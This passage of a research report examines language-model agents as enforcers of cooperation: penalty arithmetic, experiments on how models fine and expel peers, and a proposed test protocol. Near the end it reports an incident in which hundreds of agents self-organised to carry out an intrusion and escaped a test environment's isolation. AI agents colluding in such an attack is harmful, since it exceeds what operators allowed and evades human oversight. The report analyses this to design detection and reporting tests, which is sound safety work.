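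Penalties for false reports have to be large enough to deter liars without deterring honest reporters. Suppose a liar gains 20 tokens if a rival is removed, and the verifier wrongly accepts a quarter of false reports. Before any penalty, the liar expects to gain 5 tokens from a false report, so the penalty for a rejected report has to exceed 6.67 tokens. Suppose also that an honest victim gains 8 tokens in the next round if the operator removes a deviant, and the verifier wrongly rejects a fifth of valid reports. The victim will report as long as the penalty is below 32 tokens. A penalty of 10 tokens satisfies both conditions.

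A bystander gains nothing from reporting, so any penalty may keep it silent. With a penalty of 10 tokens, it expects to lose 2 tokens on each valid report. A reward of 3 tokens for each confirmed report would offset that loss, and the liar in the example would still lose by lying. Backfire has no such reward and puts reporters at risk of removal, so bystanders have good reason not to report.

Lowering an agent's score is a gentler penalty than fining it, but it works only if agents can't easily replace their identities. Under EscRepVote, an agent with a score of 0.11 could register again and return to 0.67. The designer can start newcomers below the threshold, so that a new agent's report triggers a check only if another agent supports it.

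Suspending agents instead of expelling them reduces the damage from the mistakes that remain. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of catching deviants and a 5% chance of flagging contributors, and a one-round suspension costs an agent 20 tokens. Deviating raises the agent's chance of suspension by 85 percentage points, which costs it an average of 17 tokens. This is more than the 12 tokens it would gain, so a one-round suspension is enough to deter it. False alarms cost each contributor an average of 1 token a round, whereas a wrongly expelled contributor would lose 20 tokens in every later round. Ye and Steinhardt note that milder penalties weaken deterrence, so the operator should reserve expulsion for agents that keep offending after several suspensions.

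An appeal gives an expelled agent a chance to correct the record. Suppose reviewers with new evidence overturn 80% of wrongful expulsions and 10% of correct ones. Of the 67 agents expelled in the opening example, 39 innocent agents and about two deviants would return. Guilty agents also have reason to appeal, so the operator should plan to review nearly every case. When reviewers overturn an expulsion, the system should count the original report as false, because they probably judge better than the small model that first accepted it.

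Some innocent agents will lose their appeals because it is hard to prove that one did nothing wrong. Readmitting everyone after a fixed period helps them, and it also gives victims more reason to report a partner, since that partner will eventually return. If the operator readmits all 67 agents, the 49 innocent ones together regain about 980 tokens a round. Even if all 18 deviants offend again until the detector catches them, contributors lose only about 640 tokens in total. The case for readmission is weaker when a second check has already cleared most of the innocent agents. The two or three still excluded regain about 49 tokens a round once readmitted, so it takes roughly 12 rounds to offset the losses caused by the 16 returning deviants.

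## Testing language-model agents as enforcers

Safeguards limit the damage that bad enforcers can do, but a designer also needs to know whether language models make good enforcers. A good enforcer must be willing to accept a loss to impose a sanction, and it must sanction the agent that broke the rule. Researchers have tested the first requirement more often than the second. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

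### How much models punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, as in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

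The researchers ran the game in early 2025, mostly with models from 2024. Four of the models were conventional language models, and the other three (o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini) were *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. In the table, an agent is free riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column compares reported earnings with what the agents would have earned without punishment.

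| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Tokens destroyed by punishment, per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | >99% | 0% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
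| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this raises doubts about whether the models understand deterrence. A simpler explanation for the conventional models is that none of their agents free rode, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The reasoning models did free ride, but they may have done so mainly in the group without sanctions, where nobody could fine them.

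The single run with o3-mini at high effort is the most troubling. Punishment destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round, and agents ended up with an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Agents free rode in 29.5% of decisions and chose the group without sanctions equally often. If these were the same decisions, nearly everyone who could be fined had contributed at least 15 tokens, so the fines probably fell mostly on contributors, but the main results don't report whom the models punished.

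Rewards can sustain contributions in this game if they are large enough. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains 15.4, so the others together have to give a contributor over 15.4 tokens more than they give a free rider. With fines, they would have to spend only a little over 5 tokens. However, rewards move tokens from one agent to another without losing any. GPT-4o also earned more than any other model while hardly punishing.

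Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. o1-mini's explanation of its choices included the correct observation that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff when no mechanism enforced cooperation. The agents in most of the theory also behave this way. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, and another experiment ranked the models differently.

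Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had populations of agents fish from a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. The agents could pay to punish one another and voted each round on a rule written in words, but nobody told them how their actions affected their payoffs. The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. When the fish stock recovered quickly, populations of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most in the public goods game, but its populations were among those that collapsed early when the stock recovered slowly, so a designer can't choose an enforcer by its rank in one game.

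The language-model agents could punish, but Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of punishment only in simple programs that followed fixed rules. Those programs depleted the lake sooner without punishment. With three of the language models, the experimenters instead removed the vote, the information about how well other agents were doing, or both. Populations with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 27 for populations with only the vote. This supports giving agents an explicit shared rule, but doesn't show whether their fines helped to enforce it.

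### When fines reduce contributions

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides a more direct test, though only with open-weight models of no more than 32 billion parameters. The newest were Qwen3 models from 2025. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game much like Fehr and Gächter's, with or without three-to-one fines. In four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, agents contributed less in the last round when they could fine one another, by as much as 53% of their endowment.

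Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

The comparison with people reflects less badly on these models than it seems to. Without fines, people contribute less over time, so fines can prevent a decline. Most of these models contributed more as the game went on, even without fines. By the last round, Gemma 2 was contributing 99% of its endowment and Llama 3.1 97%. When almost everyone contributes almost everything, fines can do little to raise contributions, and nearly any fine punishes a cooperator. The experiment is good evidence that these models punish when they have no reason to, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a real free rider.

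*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) found that costly punishment affected cooperation differently in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which punishment worked as it does among people. After some early fines, the group that could punish kept contributing more without further punishment.

### Whom the models punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, measured whom the agents punished. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, played the game that Herrmann and colleagues used to study antisocial punishment. In the middle columns of the table, a positive number means that agents who contributed more received more punishment.

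| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed | The same, first round only | Change in final contributions when fines were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | –0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | –2.20 |
| 3 | –0.01 | 0.01 | –2.32 |
| 7 | 0.54 | –0.54 | –1.97 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | –2.18 |
| 32 | –0.25 | –0.30 | –0.51 |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones. A player loses 0.6 for each token contributed, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, punishment at least doubled that loss. The largest model punished low contributors more, but targeting did not improve steadily with size among the models in between.

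Teo rules out revenge as the main cause, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. Teo suggests instead that the models punish the most conspicuous contributor from the start. That fits two of the three models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and switched to high contributors later. Punishing the wrong agents can't fully explain why contributions fell, because they fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, which showed no bias toward punishing either high or low contributors.

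The size of the bias also changed substantially when Teo used a different word for the sanction, and the program that read the agents' answers counted unreadable ones as zero punishment. Teo presents the result as a secondary observation that needs replication, but it is still a good reason not to let small models fine one another without a record of violations to check the fines against.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated the experiment by Jordan and colleagues on punishment as a signal of trustworthiness, using agents that ran on a larger model, GPT-4o (2024). Each agent saw one participant share nothing with another and could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish participant. In the basic version, every agent punished.

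If every agent punishes, punishment can't show which ones are trustworthy. The researchers therefore gave the agents personas with different backgrounds and personalities, after which some stopped punishing. But the agents deciding whom to trust entrusted the same share of their money, 48%, to punishers and non-punishers. They favoured punishers only when the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was and how that person might respond. They then entrusted 50% to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, whereas people had entrusted 62% and 45%.

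With both additions, punishers also returned more of the money than non-punishers did (55% versus 45%), so the agents were right to trust them. About 65% of agents punished when others would learn of it and 49% when nobody would. Cross and colleagues read the 49% as an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness, but that figure also depends on the personas the experimenters wrote. An operator who wants agents to treat punishment as a sign of trustworthiness may have to write that reasoning into the agents' prompts.

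The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o chooses the right targets, because the experimenters programmed the first participant to share nothing every time. An agent that punishes everyone would have produced the same results as one that punishes only the selfish. GPT-4o almost never punished in the public goods game, where it could also give rewards and no one free rode, so its behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in the other.

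In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* by Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), agents reliably punished the intended targets, but only because their prompts told them whom to punish. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, ate at two tables of four and split each table's bill, so ordering the expensive meal was the selfish choice. Each prompt assigned one of four strategies. For example, "moralists" cooperated and punished both deviants and agents that failed to punish, while "reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. After each meal, agents could switch to the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, and were more likely to switch if that agent was doing better.

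When the experimenters set the fine at three or six times what it cost to impose, strategies that punish deviants replaced the reluctant cooperators. When they let the model choose the amounts, reluctant cooperators took over, apparently because the model's fines were too small. Each condition had only one simulation with eight agents, so chance could have strongly affected the results, especially since an agent that was 3 points behind another copied it 95% of the time. The results tentatively support stating the size of the fine, which is easy to do, instead of leaving it to the agents.

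Agents may prefer not to punish one another at all. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that one agent give up resources to punish another. This suits a platform that supplies its own enforcement, though agents that propose an overseer might still object to giving up resources to support it.

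### Gossip and votes to expel

Cross and colleagues also had GPT-4o agents play the game by Feinberg and colleagues in which people could gossip about and exclude one another. When the agents had personas and the prompt about other people's thinking, gossip raised contributions, as it had among people. The option to exclude someone raised contributions significantly further only when the researchers also asked each agent for the best strategy to maximise its long-term earnings.

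This makes sense, since deterrence works only on agents that look ahead. When that question was replaced with one about the agent's feelings, contributions were instead higher with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion. Having the agents discuss what to do before each round raised contributions by about 7% compared with gossip and exclusion alone.

The researchers kept adding prompts until the agents reproduced most of the human results. The experiment therefore shows what prompts can make GPT-4o do, but it is weaker evidence of how agents would behave on a platform where every operator writes its own prompts.

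In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested expulsion votes with more recent models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five model families had to agree on which members to remove. In each round, every agent voted for one peer and sent a message to two others, and two-thirds of the remaining agents had to vote for the same peer to expel it. No agent had done anything wrong, and none gained by staying in the group.

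When the agents could see each member's model family, they formed factions by family and tended to follow the votes of members with the same label. The researchers scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 with true labels and from 0.55 to 0.69 with shuffled labels, but never exceeded 0.08 without labels. The agents were therefore responding to the labels and not to similarities between the underlying models. Using colour names as labels also produced factions.

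The rules may have encouraged factions. The game ended once the number of survivors matched the size of the smallest family, so a family was a natural coalition. But weaker factions also formed when the agents had to elect a leader, a task without this incentive.

Factions made expulsion harder as well as less fair. With 9 agents, labelled groups were 0.89 times as likely to finish the task as unlabelled ones, and with 12 agents, 0.61 times as likely. The agents had nothing but the labels to base their votes on, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels would still matter if one agent had plainly broken a rule. In Papua New Guinea, people punished offences against their own group more heavily even when they knew exactly what the offender had done, which suggests that clear evidence may not remove the bias.

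Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents but not from the platform that coordinates them. The agents would see a peer's record but not who built it, and the platform could still treat copies of one model as related when it weighs their reports.

### Outside the laboratory

Agents on Moltbook belong to different operators, and no experimenter decides whom they meet. Their complaints about the mbc-20 scheme show that agents will criticise others outside experiments. But posts record only what agents wrote, and an agent may warn others against a scheme and buy its tokens anyway, or call an instruction dangerous and then follow it. Posts also don't establish whether the operator asked for the complaint or whether the target changed its behaviour afterwards. To find out whether agents enforce anything, researchers would need to match posts with records of payments,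 blocked accounts and the software agents ran.

Mutual restraint failed in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that the roughly 700 agents involved had organised themselves, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed. The agents had a channel that many could read, and they could agree on a target and divide up the work. These abilities would have been enough for coordinated punishment, but the agents used them to carry out the attack.

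Some agents refused to take part, but refusing stops deviants only when they depend on those who refuse. A cheating seller needs customers, but the intruders had hundreds of helpers and lost one with each refusal. In cases like the intruders', someone has to change the other helpers' minds by objecting, or report the intruders to a person who can stop them.

Even a small chance that each of the roughly 500 other agents would report the plan might have been enough to expose it, but only if the agents decided independently. Drexler's safeguards against conspiracy depend on the same condition. An agent working on a cybersecurity exercise may also not recognize an attack as a violation, since attacking systems is part of its task.

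Investigators of such an incident should therefore count refusals, objections to other agents and reports to people separately. Many refusals are reassuring about the agents that refused, but they are not evidence that those agents would restrain the others. Designers who want reports also have to give agents a way to make them and state which conduct to report, even if that conduct would be normal in the exercise itself.

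### A test protocol

A designer can test a model as an enforcer before relying on it. The five-agent game is enough for a first test if the experimenters control who deviates. If the agents choose their own contributions and the model always contributes, there is no deviant to punish, so the test can't show whether the model punishes the right agents.

In the first stage, the experimenters should therefore script the contributions and let the tested agents decide only whom to fine. Bin Tareaf used a similar method to study bargaining. Agents received a fixed series of offers and could reject any offer to get 40 points instead, so they should have refused anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. To test fining, the experimenters can show an agent contributions of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and record how much it spends on fining each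 one.

| What to vary | Settings | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several families and sizes, alone and mixed | Whether the result depends on one model |
| Deviants among the five agents | 0, 1 and 2 | False hits when nobody is guilty, and whether enforcement survives a second deviant |
| Price of a 15-token fine | 0, 5 and 10 tokens | Whether agents misjudge the target or only refuse to pay |
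| Stakes | Tokens with no use, and tokens that buy computing time for the agent's own task | Whether agents still enforce when it affects their work |

A setting in which fines are free to impose helps separate poor judgement from reluctance to pay. If an agent fines the right target when fining is free but stops when it costs 5 tokens, its judgement is sound and the designer only has to deal with the cost, for example by refunding the fee. If it fines the wrong target even when fining is free, refunds will only lead to more wrongful fines.

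Some of the scripted agents should contribute in full but spend their earnings on something odd. A model that fines these harmless agents is punishing them for being unusual, and the designer should count those fines separately from fines caused by mistakes about who contributed.

A simple way to score the results is to count a hit when a deviant loses more than the 12 tokens it gained, and a false hit when an agent that contributed in full loses any tokens. Neither rate is enough on its own, because sanctions deter only if a deviant loses over 12 tokens more to them than a contributor does. The figures below are for three imaginary models.

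| Behaviour of the model | Average effect of sanctions on a deviant | Average effect on a contributor | Incentive to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines most deviants and few contributors | –14.4 | –1 | 13.4 |
| Fines every deviant and many contributors | –24 | –15 | 9 |
| Rewards contributors and never fines | 0 | +4 | 4 |

Only the first model would keep a self-interested agent contributing. The second catches every deviant but fails to deter them. The third never harms anyone, but its rewards are too small to deter deviants either.

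Experimenters should record how much each agent spends on fines, not just the group's total. They can then replace one tested agent with a script that fines every deviant. If the other agents stop spending on fines, they are second-order free riders, and enforcement may collapse when the one reliable enforcer leaves.

Details that seem irrelevant can also change the results. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which the prompt listed two actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Telling another model to reason step by step cut cooperation by 99 points. Experimenters should therefore repeat the test with the options in a different order, with other names for the agents and the sanction, and with the model labels hidden. They should record unreadable answers as missing, because counting them as zero makes a model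 look more lenient than it is.

The three deviant counts, three prices and two levels of stakes make 18 combinations for each model. Twenty games of ten rounds in each would give 3,600 rounds. Even that may be too few, because rare false hits can still do great damage. If a model fines no innocent agent in 100 chances, its true rate of false hits could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 29 innocent agents fined in each check of a population of 1,000 with 20 deviants. With no false hits in 1,000 chances, the rate is probably below 0.3%, or about three agents per check. These figures assume independent decisions, but decisions within one game are not fully independent, so the experimenters should add games before they add rounds.

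In the second stage, the agents choose their own contributions, and an otherwise identical set of groups plays without fines. The test is informative only if contributions without fines are low enough to leave room for improvement. Experimenters can arrange this by telling some agents to maximise their own tokens. They should compare the agents' earnings after fines as well as their contributions, since punishment can raise contributions but lower earnings.

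None of this would show how agents respond to a plan like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. To test this, experimenters can give a group of agents real tools, a shared message board and a clear rule, and script one agent to propose breaking the rule. They can then count how many agents join, refuse, object or report the plan to a person. Repeating the test with one agent, ten agents and half the group already taking part would show whether agents still hold back once many others have joined. The target should be harmless, and the experimenters should check for themselves that the test environment is isolated before they start, because isolation failed in July.
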